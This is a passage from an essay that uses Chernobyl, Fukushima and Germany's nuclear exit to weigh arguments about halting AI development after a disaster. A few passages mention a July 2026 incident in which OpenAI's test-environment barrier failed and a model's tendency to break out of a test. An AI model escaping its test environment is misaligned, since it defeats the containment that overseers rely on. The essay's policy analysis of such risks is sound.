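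Chernobyl weakens the argument from equal treatment, whose first premise is that the authorities would close a reactor after a comparable failure, because the Soviet authorities reopened three reactors of the same design on the same site. It also gives little support to the argument for continuing, since few people would take the Soviet government of 1986 as a model for weighing public risk.

### Changes to the other RBMKs

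The Soviet Union had 14 other RBMKs when Unit 4 exploded. It modified them instead of scrapping them, but did not add Western-style containment buildings. Engineers put 80 to 90 extra neutron absorbers into each core and required operators to keep the equivalent of 43 to 48 control rods available, up from 26 to 30. Both changes weakened the void effect, and slightly more enriched fuel made up for the lost neutrons. Redesigned control rods no longer sped up the reaction as they entered the core, and they took 12 seconds to insert instead of 18. A separate fast system could shut the reactor down in under 2.5 seconds. Operators could no longer bypass the emergency systems while the reactor was running.

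The Soviet Union opened two more RBMKs after the accident, Ignalina 2 in 1987 and Smolensk 3 in 1990. Seven RBMKs still run, all in Russia: two at Leningrad, two at Kursk and three at Smolensk. Leningrad 3 was meant to last 30 years but has permission to run until 2030, when it will be about 50, according to *From reactors to shipping*, an article from the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. The World Nuclear Association expects the last RBMKs to close by the mid-2030s (*Russia*). Russia is replacing them with water-cooled, water-moderated reactors, two of which are under construction at Leningrad, according to World Nuclear News' *Steam generators progress for Leningrad II and MBIR* (2026).

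The modifications seem to have worked. Based on their start and closure dates, RBMKs had run for roughly 80 reactor-years before the accident and have run for nearly 500 since without another disaster. At the earlier rate, there would have been about six more. However, a rate based on one accident is a very rough guide. If the true risk had always been one disaster in 500 reactor-years, there would still have been about a 15 percent chance of at least one by April 1986 and nearly a 40 percent chance of none afterward. The engineering is better evidence than the count, because engineers knew what had gone wrong and could measure whether they had changed it.

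### Where nuclear power did stop

Italy had no RBMKs, but it still gave up nuclear power. In November 1987 large majorities voted against nuclear power on three referendum questions, which dealt with the government's power to override local objections to a site, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the state utility's part in nuclear projects abroad. None asked whether to close the existing plants, but politicians treated the result as a rejection of the technology. The government stopped work on a large new plant at Montalto di Castro, and by 1990 it had permanently closed the country's last reactors.

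Italy tried to bring nuclear power back, but about 94 percent of voters rejected it in another referendum in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. Giorgia Meloni's government has since tried again, and in 2025 the cabinet approved a bill that would let it write a new legal framework for nuclear power. Italy's phase-out has lasted far longer than Sweden's did, though the country has kept using nuclear electricity because it imports a good deal of power from France.

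Ukraine, where the accident happened, banned new reactors for only three years. Its parliament passed a moratorium in August 1990, while Ukraine was still part of the Soviet Union, and repealed it in October 1993. By then the country was independent and desperately short of energy. Nobody had shown that the new reactors were safer than the ones that had worried parliament in 1990. Ukraine started three more reactors by 2004, all of a different design from Chernobyl's, and came to depend on nuclear power for more than half its electricity.

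Lithuania closed its two RBMKs at Ignalina because the European Union made this a condition of membership. Unit 1 stopped at the end of 2004 and Unit 2 at the end of 2009. Bulgaria and Slovakia accepted similar terms, and the three countries closed eight early Soviet reactors between them, according to World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession*. Ignalina had supplied most of Lithuania's electricity, and the country went from exporting power to importing much of what it used. In a 2008 referendum, nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep the plant open longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Lithuania is a better case for the argument from regret than the United States after Three Mile Island, because its reactors did stop and the losses were clear. But whether closing Ignalina did more harm than good depends on how dangerous the modified reactors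 still were.

France continued to expand nuclear power after the accident, connecting about 20 more reactors to the grid by the end of 1999, when nuclear power supplied around three-quarters of its electricity. But it started building only two of those reactors after the accident. Like the United States after 1979, France was mostly finishing reactors already under construction, and by this time it had nearly all the reactors it needed.

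Dependence on nuclear power explains which countries abandoned it after Chernobyl better than technical similarity to the Chernobyl plant does. The Soviet Union kept running reactors of the same design, while Italy gave up nuclear power although it had none of that design. Reactors supplied only a few percent of Italy's electricity, so it could easily do without them, whereas France would have had to replace the source of most of its power. Ukraine changed its policy when it needed the energy, and Lithuania closed a plant it relied on only because it wanted to join the European Union, which required the closure. These are too few countries to establish a rule, and West Germany fits the pattern less well, because the accident turned its main opposition party against nuclear power even though the country had a substantial nuclear industry. Still, these cases are a reason to think that an AI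 accident might have its largest effect where people could most easily do without the technology, rather than where it was most dangerous.

### "Our reactors are different"

After Chernobyl, Western nuclear companies said that such an accident could not happen to them. In *Reduce Risk of Nuclear Energy*, Acton (2011), a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, recalled the claim that an RBMK had about as much in common with a modern Western reactor as a dinghy has with an ocean liner. Acton thought the industry was right but persuaded few people because it had already lost the public's trust.

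The defence was largely right about the engineering. A Western water-moderated reactor would not have run away in the same way, and most had a strong containment building like the one that held at Three Mile Island. But the defence rules out only a repeat of this accident. In 2011, reactors of American design, with containments, melted down at Fukushima after a tsunami flooded their backup generators. Some of what went wrong at Chernobyl also had little to do with graphite and could happen at any plant. The operators were improvising during a badly planned test, and the people who knew about the flaw in the control rods had not made sure that the operators knew too.

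Suppose, then, that one company's AI causes a disaster and a competitor says that its own models are different. To be as good as the reactor companies' defence, the claim would need to go roughly like this:

- P1: Investigators know what caused the accident.
- P2: The competitor's models lack that cause, and outsiders can check this.
- P3: If the models failed in some other way, a separate barrier would still limit the harm.
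- Conclusion: The accident is no reason to stop the competitor.

P1 and P2 are much harder to establish for AI than for reactors. Engineers can calculate a void coefficient, but there is no comparable number for a model's tendency to break out of a test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants companies to be required to prove that their systems are safe before they build AI that matches human abilities. But in a Handelsblatt interview, *„Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden“* (2026), he conceded that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI, though fairly simple for an aircraft. The leading models are large neural networks trained in broadly similar ways, so a company that pointed to its rival's accident might be more like the manager of another RBMK than like a French utility talking about Chernobyl.

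P3 looks more promising, because a barrier can work even if nobody understands what it contains. A company could invite outsiders to attack its test environment and publish what they found. But it would have to show that the barrier holds against its most capable models, and OpenAI's barrier failed in July 2026. Even a company that established all three premises would face the problem Acton described, since people who distrust the industry have little reason to believe what it says about how its companies differ.

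### Waiting for an AI Chernobyl

In February 2026 Russell told an Indian broadcaster about a private conversation with the head of an AI company, whom Russell did not name. The executive thought the outlook so bad that a disaster as large as Chernobyl was the best outcome to hope for, since it would push governments into regulating AI, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Russell gave the reasoning more fully after the July incident, in a podcast quoted by Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. Put together with Russell's own account of why companies keep racing, it goes something like this:

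- P1: No AI company can stop alone, because its investors would replace its chief executive and its competitors would carry on.
- P2: Governments will not step in until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.
- P3: After such a disaster, they will step in effectively.
- P4: If they never step in, a much larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe may follow.
- Conclusion: A Chernobyl-scale disaster is the best case.

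The remark is secondhand and anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what AI executives think in general. It is also a forecast about governments, and someone can believe it without wanting a disaster. "Chernobyl-scale" is vague because Chernobyl's death toll could be anywhere from a few thousand to many tens of thousands.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made a more specific forecast to the Guardian in November 2026. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he said (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He had in mind an AI-powered attack on energy systems that caused a massive brownout. People could recover from it, he thought, but it might make world leaders other than Donald Trump pay attention. That exception is large because the American government has more power than any other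 over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Chernobyl does give P3 some support. In August 1986, Soviet scientists described the accident so openly at a meeting in Vienna that one attendee was astonished, according to Live Science's *There Are Still 10 Chernobyl-Style Reactors Operating Across Russia*. In September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One required countries to tell others quickly about any accident whose radiation might cross a border, which the Soviet Union had failed to do. The other arranged for emergency help. In 1989, the world's nuclear operators founded an association to inspect one another's plants, much as INPO already did in the United States.

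Rules about how to build and run a reactor came more slowly. Governments did not adopt a general treaty on nuclear safety until 1994. The treaty requires each country to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power and to submit reports for other countries to review, but it sets no penalties for countries that fail to comply. No international body gained the power to license a reactor or shut one down.

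If P1 is right, a rule would help the executive in Russell's story only if it bound all the leading companies at once, including those in other countries. After Chernobyl, each government decided for itself. Italy gave up nuclear power, while the Soviet Union started up two new RBMKs. Outsiders eventually got Chernobyl's remaining reactors and the Ignalina plant closed, 10 to 23 years after the accident, by offering money or EU membership in return. An AI treaty modelled on the 1986 agreements would require governments to report a serious accident promptly but would leave every company free to train its next model.

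## Japan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of north-eastern Japan. The three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the plant's outside power, so diesel generators took over the cooling. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the generators and electrical panels. Over the next few days the fuel in the three reactors melted, and hydrogen explosions blew apart several buildings. About 160,000 people fled, and some areas are still unlivable, according to Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*.

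### Deaths from radiation and from the evacuation

The earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people. The reactor accident killed far fewer, mostly through causes other than radiation. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) wrote that nobody had yet directly attributed a death to radiation, and cited a projection of 130 deaths in the long run. But the Japanese government had accepted in 2018 that radiation caused one plant worker's fatal lung cancer, though its compensation rules do not require proof of cause in each case.

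The same brief put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232. Many of the dead were old or ill people whom staff had hurried out of hospitals and nursing homes. Others died over the following months and years after losing their homes and usual care. Fukushima Prefecture's count has since passed 2,300, although it includes some deaths that had more to do with the tsunami than with the reactors.

The evacuation probably killed at least ten times as many people as the radiation will. Some evacuees would have received dangerous doses if they had stayed, but a slower and smaller evacuation would probably have saved lives. This complicates any comparison between the harm of the accident and the harm of the reaction to it, because a precaution caused most of the deaths that people attribute to the accident.

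### How the reactors stopped

Japan had 54 reactors, 37 of which were running when the earthquake struck. They stopped over the next 14 months, without any law or general order requiring it. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked one company to close its Hamaoka plant, which was in an area where seismologists expected a great earthquake, and the company complied in May 2011. Most of the other reactors ran until their next routine inspection, which Japanese rules required about every 13 months. They then stayed shut because the government had demanded new safety tests and local leaders were unwilling to agree to a restart. The last reactor, Tomari 3 on the northern island of Hokkaido, stopped on 5 May 2012.

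Keeping reactors off after their routine inspections was an odd safety measure. If they were too dangerous to restart, they should have been shut down in March 2011 rather than left running for another year, because the inspections did not make them more dangerous. The timing makes more sense as politics, because a governor who would not have dared to switch off a working reactor could decline to approve a restart.

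The government soon made an exception for two reactors at the Ohi plant because it feared a summer power shortage around Osaka. The reactors ran from July 2012 until September 2013. After that, Japan had no nuclear power for nearly two years.

Before the accident, the body that regulated nuclear power and the body that promoted it both belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). In September 2012 the government replaced the old regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is independent of METI. The NRA's new rules took effect on 8 July 2013. According to METI's *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, the rules require stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, backup power where floods will not reach it, and equipment to keep an accident from getting worse. They also cover volcanoes, tornadoes, forest fires and deliberate aircraft crashes.

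### What each reactor had to pass

To restart a reactor, its owner first applies to the NRA, which reviews the changes to the reactor's design, the plans for building them and the operating rules. Before approving the design changes, the NRA normally publishes a draft of its findings and takes public comments for a month. In November 2024 the NRA rejected the application for Tsuruga 2 because the owner could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

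The review also depends on honest data from the owner. In January 2026 the NRA halted its review of Hamaoka 3 and 4 after their owner, Chubu Electric, admitted falsifying earthquake-resistance data, according to the Renewable Energy Institute's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Targets from Impossible (2030) to Hardly Achievable (2040)* (2026). The company withdrew both applications in September, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*. It had filed the first in 2014.

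The owner then has to build what it promised, which can take longer than the review. The NRA approved Tokai 2, north-east of Tokyo, in 2018. In 2023 the owner found defects in the foundations of the new sea wall, including gaps in the concrete, and it now expects to finish the safety work in February 2029, according to 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026). NRA inspectors check each reactor before and after it starts up.

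The rules also require a separate facility from which staff could keep the reactor under control after a terrorist attack. Owners had five years to finish it after the NRA approved their main construction plans. The NRA enforced this deadline at first, and the Sendai 1 reactor, in the south-west, stopped for eight months in 2020 because its facility was late. In August 2026 the NRA said it would count the five years from the start of operation instead. Onagawa 2 will therefore not have to stop in December, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Even an independent regulator can thus relax a restart condition after a reactor has restarted.

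Owners also need the consent of the prefecture and the host town. The law does not require it, as JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026) points out, but in practice companies wait for it. (JAIF, the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, is the industry's trade body.)

Finally, residents can sue, and a court can stop a reactor that the NRA has approved. In March 2016 a district court barred two reactors on the west coast, Takahama 3 and 4, from running. Unit 3 had to shut down about two weeks after it returned to commercial operation. A higher court overturned the order a year later. In December 2017 another court stopped Ikata 3 because of the danger from a volcano about 130 kilometres away, and that order lasted nine months. In 2021 a court barred Tokai 2 from running because most of the surrounding municipalities had no adequate evacuation plan.

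JAIF's dates show how unevenly this process has gone:

| Reactor | Applied | NRA decision | Back in commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | Approved September 2014 | September 2015 |
| Takahama 3 | July 2013 | Approved February 2015 | February 2016 |
| Onagawa 2 | December 2013 | Approved February 2020 | December 2024 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | September 2013 | Approved December 2017 | April 2026 |
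| Tomari 3 | July 2013 | Approved July 2025 | Expected in 2027 |
| Tsuruga 2 | November 2015 | Refused November 2024 | – |

### Restarted, retired and idle

Sendai 1 restarted in August 2015 and Sendai 2 in October. Nine reactors had restarted by the end of 2018 and 15 by late 2026. The median wait between application and commercial operation was about five years. The restarted reactors do not all run at once, because each stops for regular inspections.

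Twelve of the 15 reactors that Japan has restarted are pressurised water reactors, which keep the water in the core from boiling. The reactors at Fukushima were boiling water reactors, and none of that type restarted until Onagawa 2 in 2024. The reactors most like those in the accident took longest to restart in Japan, whereas in the Soviet Union they were running again within months of Chernobyl.

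Companies have permanently closed 21 of the 54 reactors without ever restarting them. Ten were at Fukushima Daiichi and its neighbour, Fukushima Daini, which the tsunami also flooded but where no fuel melted. Nine of the other 11 had capacities below 600 megawatts, about half that of a large modern reactor, so they would have earned little to pay for expensive upgrades.

The remaining 18 reactors have neither restarted nor closed. Three of them, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, have not run since an earthquake damaged the plant in 2007, so the accident did not cause all of the shutdowns.

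TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, on the coast of Niigata Prefecture, is the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. The NRA approved Units 6 and 7 in 2017 but barred TEPCO from running them between 2021 and 2023 because of security failures, including a worker's use of a colleague's pass to enter the control room. Niigata's governor agreed to the restart in November 2025. TEPCO started Unit 6 in January 2026, soon had to stop it, and started it again on 9 February. A small electrical leak then caused another delay, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026). The unit entered commercial operation on 16 April, 14 years after it had stopped.

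TEPCO had already postponed Unit 7 until 2029 or 2030, and in November 2026 it announced a further delay because of a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*). TEPCO has not decided what to do with the other five units.

When Niigata accepted the restart, it asked the national government to confirm seven points, including better evacuation routes and shelters. It accepted promises, though it could have required the roads to be finished first. A year later, work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, and none of the 88 road projects was finished, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026). By then Unit 6 had been selling power for seven months.

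### Deaths from dearer electricity

The most cited evidence that Japan's halt did more harm than the accident comes from Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*. They used monthly figures from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities, where 28 percent of the population lived. The figures covered electricity prices, household spending on electricity, temperatures and deaths. Their argument has three steps:

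- The halt raised electricity prices, because power companies replaced uranium with imported coal, gas and oil. Prices rose most where companies had relied heavily on nuclear power: by 38 percent in the Tokyo region between January 2011 and December 2014, but by only 15 percent in Chugoku, which had used very little.
- Households used less electricity one to two months after a price rise, especially in winter. Most Japanese homes heat with electricity.
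- Very cold months killed more people when electricity cost more.

The second and third steps compare regions whose prices rose at different times and by different amounts. The government had to approve each rise, so a sudden jump in demand could not have caused it, which makes the method fairly convincing. Neidell and colleagues estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Dividing that number by 0.28 gives the figure of more than 4,500 for the whole country.

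The claim that the halt killed more people than the accident depends on applying the estimate for the big cities to the entire country, as their 2020 brief acknowledges. The radiation and evacuation deaths in the brief add up to 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths estimated for the cities. People outside the big cities may be older, or may heat their homes with kerosene, so the true national figure could be higher or lower.

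The estimate has other weaknesses. Electricity prices would have risen somewhat even without the halt, because oil was expensive in those years, and they rose by 14 percent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. The spending data also leave out people who live alone, many of whom are old and vulnerable to cold. On the other hand, the estimate covers only deaths connected with the price of electricity, so it would miss deaths from the extra air pollution.

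Some accounts gave much higher death tolls than the study. Conca (2019), in *Shutting Down All Of Japan’s Nuclear Plants After Fukushima*, claimed that the closures had killed more people than the earthquake and tsunami, which killed about 20,000. That claim implies a toll over four times the study's national estimate, though it covers a longer period.

A fairer test would compare the 4,500 deaths with the harm that the halt prevented. If the 50 reactors that the accident had not wrecked had kept running until the end of 2014, they would have added about 190 reactor-years. Japan had had one such accident in roughly 1,500 reactor-years, so at that rate the chance of another was about one in eight. If another accident would have killed 2,500 people, the halt saved about 300 lives on average. Deaths alone would justify the halt only if the next accident would have killed about 35,000 people.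 A rate based on one accident could be badly wrong, and deaths are not the only harm, since 160,000 people also fled. Even so, the comparison supports the argument from regret. The halt also cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year in replacement fuel, or 0.65 percent of Japan's GDP.

However, the calculation covers a long halt, and Japan could have had a shorter one. After Three Mile Island, the owners of similar American reactors made changes and restarted them within months. The study does not rule out a halt of that length, which would have left time to move the backup generators to higher ground.

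### A national halt that became a test of each reactor

Japan never settled on a permanent end to nuclear power, whereas Germany decided in the months after the accident to close its reactors for good. Japan's halt began as a series of local refusals to allow restarts and became nationwide, with no clear condition for ending it. From July 2013, each reactor had to pass a separate test before it could restart.

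Japan supports the prediction of a halt better than the American or Soviet cases do. It got about 30 percent of its electricity from reactors before the accident, yet it shut them all down for a time. This also counts against the pattern after Chernobyl, when countries that depended on nuclear power mostly kept it. Dependence mattered more when Japan restarted its reactors. METI justifies the restarts partly by Japan's reliance on the Middle East for more than 90 percent of its crude oil, much as Carter cited Iran in 1979. The government's 2025 energy plan also cites the power that AI data centres will need. A prediction of a halt in AI based on Japan should therefore include a gradual and partial recovery.

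The best numbers for the argument from regret come from Japan, but its third premise, that stopping AI would also do more harm than the incident, does not follow from them. The deaths in the study came from losing a service that people already used to keep warm. A pause in training new AI models would leave existing models running. It would delay any benefits from better models, possibly including lives saved, but that loss is different in kind and much harder to estimate. Switching off models that hospitals or power companies already rely on would be closer to what Japan did.

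Japan's example most strengthens the argument from equal treatment, because the country eventually shut every reactor, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Applied to AI, the same treatment would stop OpenAI's competitors as well as OpenAI, and let each resume only after an independent regulator had approved its systems. It would also mean accepting that a company might wait two years or thirteen, and that some would never be allowed to resume.

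## Germany's nuclear exit

Germany went further than Japan after Fukushima and permanently closed all its reactors, although none had been damaged. People who think one accident can frighten a country into a costly mistake often cite the closure, but Germany had first decided to give up nuclear power in 2000, fourteen years after the last major reactor accident. In 2011 the government cancelled an extension it had granted the reactors only months earlier.

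### Opposition before and after Chernobyl

In February 1975, people from the wine-growing villages around Wyhl, in south-west Germany, occupied the site of a planned reactor because they feared for their vines and their health. The reactor was never built. On 31 March 1979, about 100,000 people marched in Hanover against a planned nuclear waste centre at Gorleben. The accident at Three Mile Island had happened three days earlier, but the farmers who led the march had set out on their tractors before it. Anti-nuclear activists helped found the Green party in 1980, and it entered the federal parliament in 1983.

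Chernobyl brought this opposition into one of the two largest parties. Radioactive rain fell on southern Germany in the spring of 1986, and parents kept their children out of sandpits. That August the Social Democrats (SPD), then out of government, resolved to end nuclear power within ten years. The governing conservative and liberal parties rejected a phase-out and instead created a ministry for the environment and nuclear safety, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The end of nuclear power* (2011). West Germany opened its last three reactors in 1988 and 1989, and its utilities ordered no more. East Germany's six Soviet-designed reactors shut down around reunification in 1990.

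### The agreement of 2000 and the extension of 2010

The SPD and the Greens won the 1998 election, and in June 2000 their government reached an agreement with the companies that owned Germany's 19 remaining reactors. Each reactor could generate a fixed amount of additional electricity, calculated from a working life of about 32 years, and then had to close. Owners could transfer these allowances between reactors, usually from an older one to a newer one. Together, the allowances equalled about fifteen years of output at the then-current rate. In return, the government promised not to disrupt the reactors' operation as long as they were safe.

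Parliament made the agreement law in 2002 and banned new nuclear power plants. Two small, old reactors closed over the next three years. Angela Merkel, a conservative, became chancellor in 2005 in coalition with the SPD. She kept the phase-out, though reluctantly, according to the Duitsland Instituut, a Dutch centre for the study of Germany.

After the 2009 election, Merkel formed a new coalition with the Free Democrats (FDP), who favoured nuclear power. In late 2010 the coalition extended the operating lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by fourteen. The law postponed the exit to the mid-2030s but did not cancel it, and it kept the ban on new plants.

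### From moratorium to law in 2011

The extension had been in force for three months when the reactors at Fukushima melted down. On 14 March 2011 Merkel suspended it for three months, and the next day the government announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down during that time. An eighth, Krümmel, was already off and had hardly run since a transformer fire in 2007. Courts later found the order to close the two reactors at Biblis unlawful, partly because the authorities, acting in haste, had not given the owner a hearing. Despite the moratorium, Merkel's party lost power on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, a state with four reactors, after 58 years in government, and a Green became premier.

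The government asked two groups for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of technical experts, reported in May that German plants could withstand many severe external hazards, though the reactors already shut down would not survive being hit by an aircraft. The other group was a 17-member ethics commission that included politicians, academics, church leaders and a chemical company's chief executive. It acknowledged in its report that Fukushima had changed people's perception of the risks of nuclear power but not the risks themselves. Some members thought the worst possible accident had no clear limit and so should not be weighed against ordinary risks. Others were willing to weigh it against the risks of coal and other sources. Both camps concluded that Germany should leave nuclear power because safer sources could replace it. The commission thought this was possible within a decade,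 according to BASE, the federal office for the safety of nuclear waste management.

Parliament passed the new law on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. Eight reactors lost their permission to generate power on 6 August. The law cancelled the 2010 extension and restored the 2002 allowances. It also set a final closing date for each of the other nine reactors, the last at the end of 2022.

| Closed | Reason | Reactors closed | Reactors left |
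|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Agreement of 2000 and law of 2002 | 2 | 17 |
| 2011 | Moratorium and new law | 8 | 9 |
| 2015–2019 | Closing dates in the 2011 law | 3 | 6 |
| 31 December 2021 | Closing dates in the 2011 law | 3 | 3 |
| 15 April 2023 | Closing date of 2022, postponed by 15 weeks | 3 | 0 |

How much Fukushima hastened Germany's nuclear exit depends on which earlier law is used for comparison. Most of the reactors would have run for at least another decade under the 2010 law. Under the 2002 law, several of the eight reactors closed in 2011 would have used up their electricity allowances within a year or two, and the newest reactors would have closed in the early 2020s, about when they did.

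### The last closures and the compensation

The three remaining reactors, the last that West Germany had opened, were due to close in 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February caused an energy crisis. The Greens, by then back in government, were willing to keep two of the reactors in reserve over the winter, while the FDP wanted all three to run into 2024. Chancellor Olaf Scholz overruled both parties in October and let all three run until 15 April 2023 without new fuel.

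In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 law but ruled that the state owed the owners some compensation for allowances they could no longer use and for money they had spent relying on the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, of which €1.4 billion went to Vattenfall, owned by the Swedish state. The government also had to refund more than €6 billion because the court struck down, for unrelated reasons, a nuclear fuel tax introduced alongside the extension. The owners had paid about €24 billion into a public fund for storing their waste.

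Friedrich Merz, the conservative chancellor since May 2025, has called the exit a serious strategic mistake. But he governs with the SPD, and the government has no active plan to reopen reactors or build new ones. Experts in its economy ministry reportedly doubt that small reactors are ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). The far-right Alternative for Germany proposed a return to nuclear power in March 2026, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported. In June, a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers told the government that reopening reactors was "technically feasible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Reopening becomes less feasible every month as workers dismantle the plants.

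### The cost estimate

The main study of what the exit cost is *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022). Nobody can observe a Germany that kept its reactors, so the three economists had to model one. Deschenes (2022) describes their method in *Out of phase*. They used data on German power plants from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning program to predict how much electricity each plant would generate in a given hour. Its inputs were demand, coal and gas prices, wind and solar output, and grid bottlenecks. They then ran the program once with the reactors Germany actually had and once with the closed reactors still running. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the exit's effect.

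In the model, coal plants and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output, and wholesale prices rose. The cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths due to air pollution.

These figures are lower than the ones that made the study famous. A working paper from December 2019, with data up to 2017, put the cost at about $12 billion a year, or nearly €11 billion at the time, and attributed over 70 percent of it to about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The published range is between a quarter and nearly three-quarters lower. Deaths account for most of the cost in both versions, so the number of deaths, or the value placed on each one, has probably fallen too. People who quote the 1,100 deaths should at least say that the figure comes from the earlier version.

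Another study also suggests that 1,100 deaths a year is too high. Liebig-Gonglach, Neunhäuserer and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Burden of Disease*, estimated how many years of life Germans lost in 2015 because of pollution from the country's coal plants. They got about 14,300 years for fine particles and 19,400 for nitrogen dioxide, and warned that adding the two would count some deaths twice. Coal plants generated about 270 terawatt-hours that year. The closures of 2011 removed about 40 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year, so even if coal had replaced all of it, the exit would account for only about 15 percent of the coal power, or 2,100 to 2,900 of the years of life lost. If each victim lost ten years, the exit would have killed 200 to 300 people a year.

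This check is rough because the two studies make different assumptions about how deadly a given amount of pollution is. Liebig-Gonglach and colleagues also counted only certain diseases, so the true number could be higher. But a few hundred deaths a year for a decade would still be more than the radiation from Fukushima will probably cause. WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, gives a much higher total of 24,000 premature deaths in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, or about 1,700 a year if spread over the 14 years after 2011.

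### Replies to the estimate

Defenders of the exit usually answer that Germany replaced its reactors with wind and solar power. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) points out that since 2010, renewable power had grown nearly twice as fast as nuclear power had shrunk, and that the power sector's emissions fell by more than 15 percent between 2010 and 2017. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) call it misleading to say that the exit increased Germany's use of coal, because coal and nuclear power both declined.

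These figures are correct, but they measure change from Germany's past, while Jarvis and colleagues estimate what would have happened if Germany had also kept its reactors. A country that builds enough wind farms to replace either its reactors or some of its coal plants, but closes the reactors, burns more coal than it had to, even if it burns less than before.

A better reply is that Germany might not have built so many wind and solar farms if it had kept its reactors. The same SPD–Green government passed both the phase-out and the law that guaranteed high prices for renewable power, and many of the same people supported both. Any estimate of the exit's cost therefore depends on how many of those farms one thinks Germany would have built anyway. According to Deschenes, the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables and still found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost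 nuclear output.

In *Nuclear phase-out*, Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025) built a "synthetic Germany" from other European countries with nuclear power, weighted to match Germany's emissions and economy before 2011. It was 52 percent Czechia and 31 percent the Netherlands, with smaller shares of France, Sweden and Spain. After 2011, Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose above those of the synthetic country. The gap began to close in 2017 and had nearly disappeared by 2023, which Loiacono and colleagues attribute mainly to the growth of renewables.

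The study by Loiacono and colleagues supports the view that the extra pollution was temporary, but it has two weaknesses. The method assumes that the exit did not affect the comparison countries. Germany trades electricity with Czechia, the Netherlands and France, and if their power plants burned more fuel to replace its lost reactors, the method would understate the damage. A second method also showed that the rise in emissions between 2011 and 2017 came mainly from oil. Germany makes very little electricity from oil, so some of that rise probably had other causes.

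The financial cost of Germany's nuclear exit is disputed, as is its effect on pollution. The engineer Jan Emblemsvåg estimated that Germany would have spent about €600 billion less if it had kept its reactors instead of expanding renewables so quickly. *Critical response to the scientific article*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, rejects that analysis as scientifically untenable. Jarvis and colleagues do not rely on Emblemsvåg's analysis.

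### The accidents that Germany avoided

The exit also removed the risk of a German reactor accident and the need to store more waste. A year after the last closures, BASE's president said the country had become safer. The final amount of waste is now known, which BASE thinks helps the search for a burial site. Germany would have needed a site even without the exit, however, because its reactors had already produced decades' worth of waste.

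Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents at level 7 of the INES scale, or one per 7,250 reactor-years. At that rate, eight reactors would have a level-7 accident about once in 900 years. An exit costing €3 billion a year would therefore be worthwhile only if such an accident cost about €2.7 trillion or more. At €8 billion a year, the figure is about €7 trillion. The Japanese government puts the cost of Fukushima at 23.4 trillion yen, or roughly €150 billion.

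An accident in a densely populated part of Germany might cost several times as much, but it would have to cost at least eighteen times as much to change the result. Someone who agreed with the first camp on the ethics commission would object to the whole calculation, because they think an accident whose damage has no clear limit should not be included in an average. But coal also kills people, and a country that refuses to weigh the two risks still chooses one of them.

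The German figures therefore support the second premise of the argument from regret, even after accounting for the accidents that stopping prevented. They show most clearly that Germany closed its power plants in the wrong order, since it could have closed coal plants first and run the reactors until they wore out.

### Russian gas

Critics also blame the exit for Germany's dependence on Russian fuel. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) says that Germany bet on Russian gas to back up wind and solar power and make the reactors unnecessary, and that the bet failed disastrously after the invasion of Ukraine.

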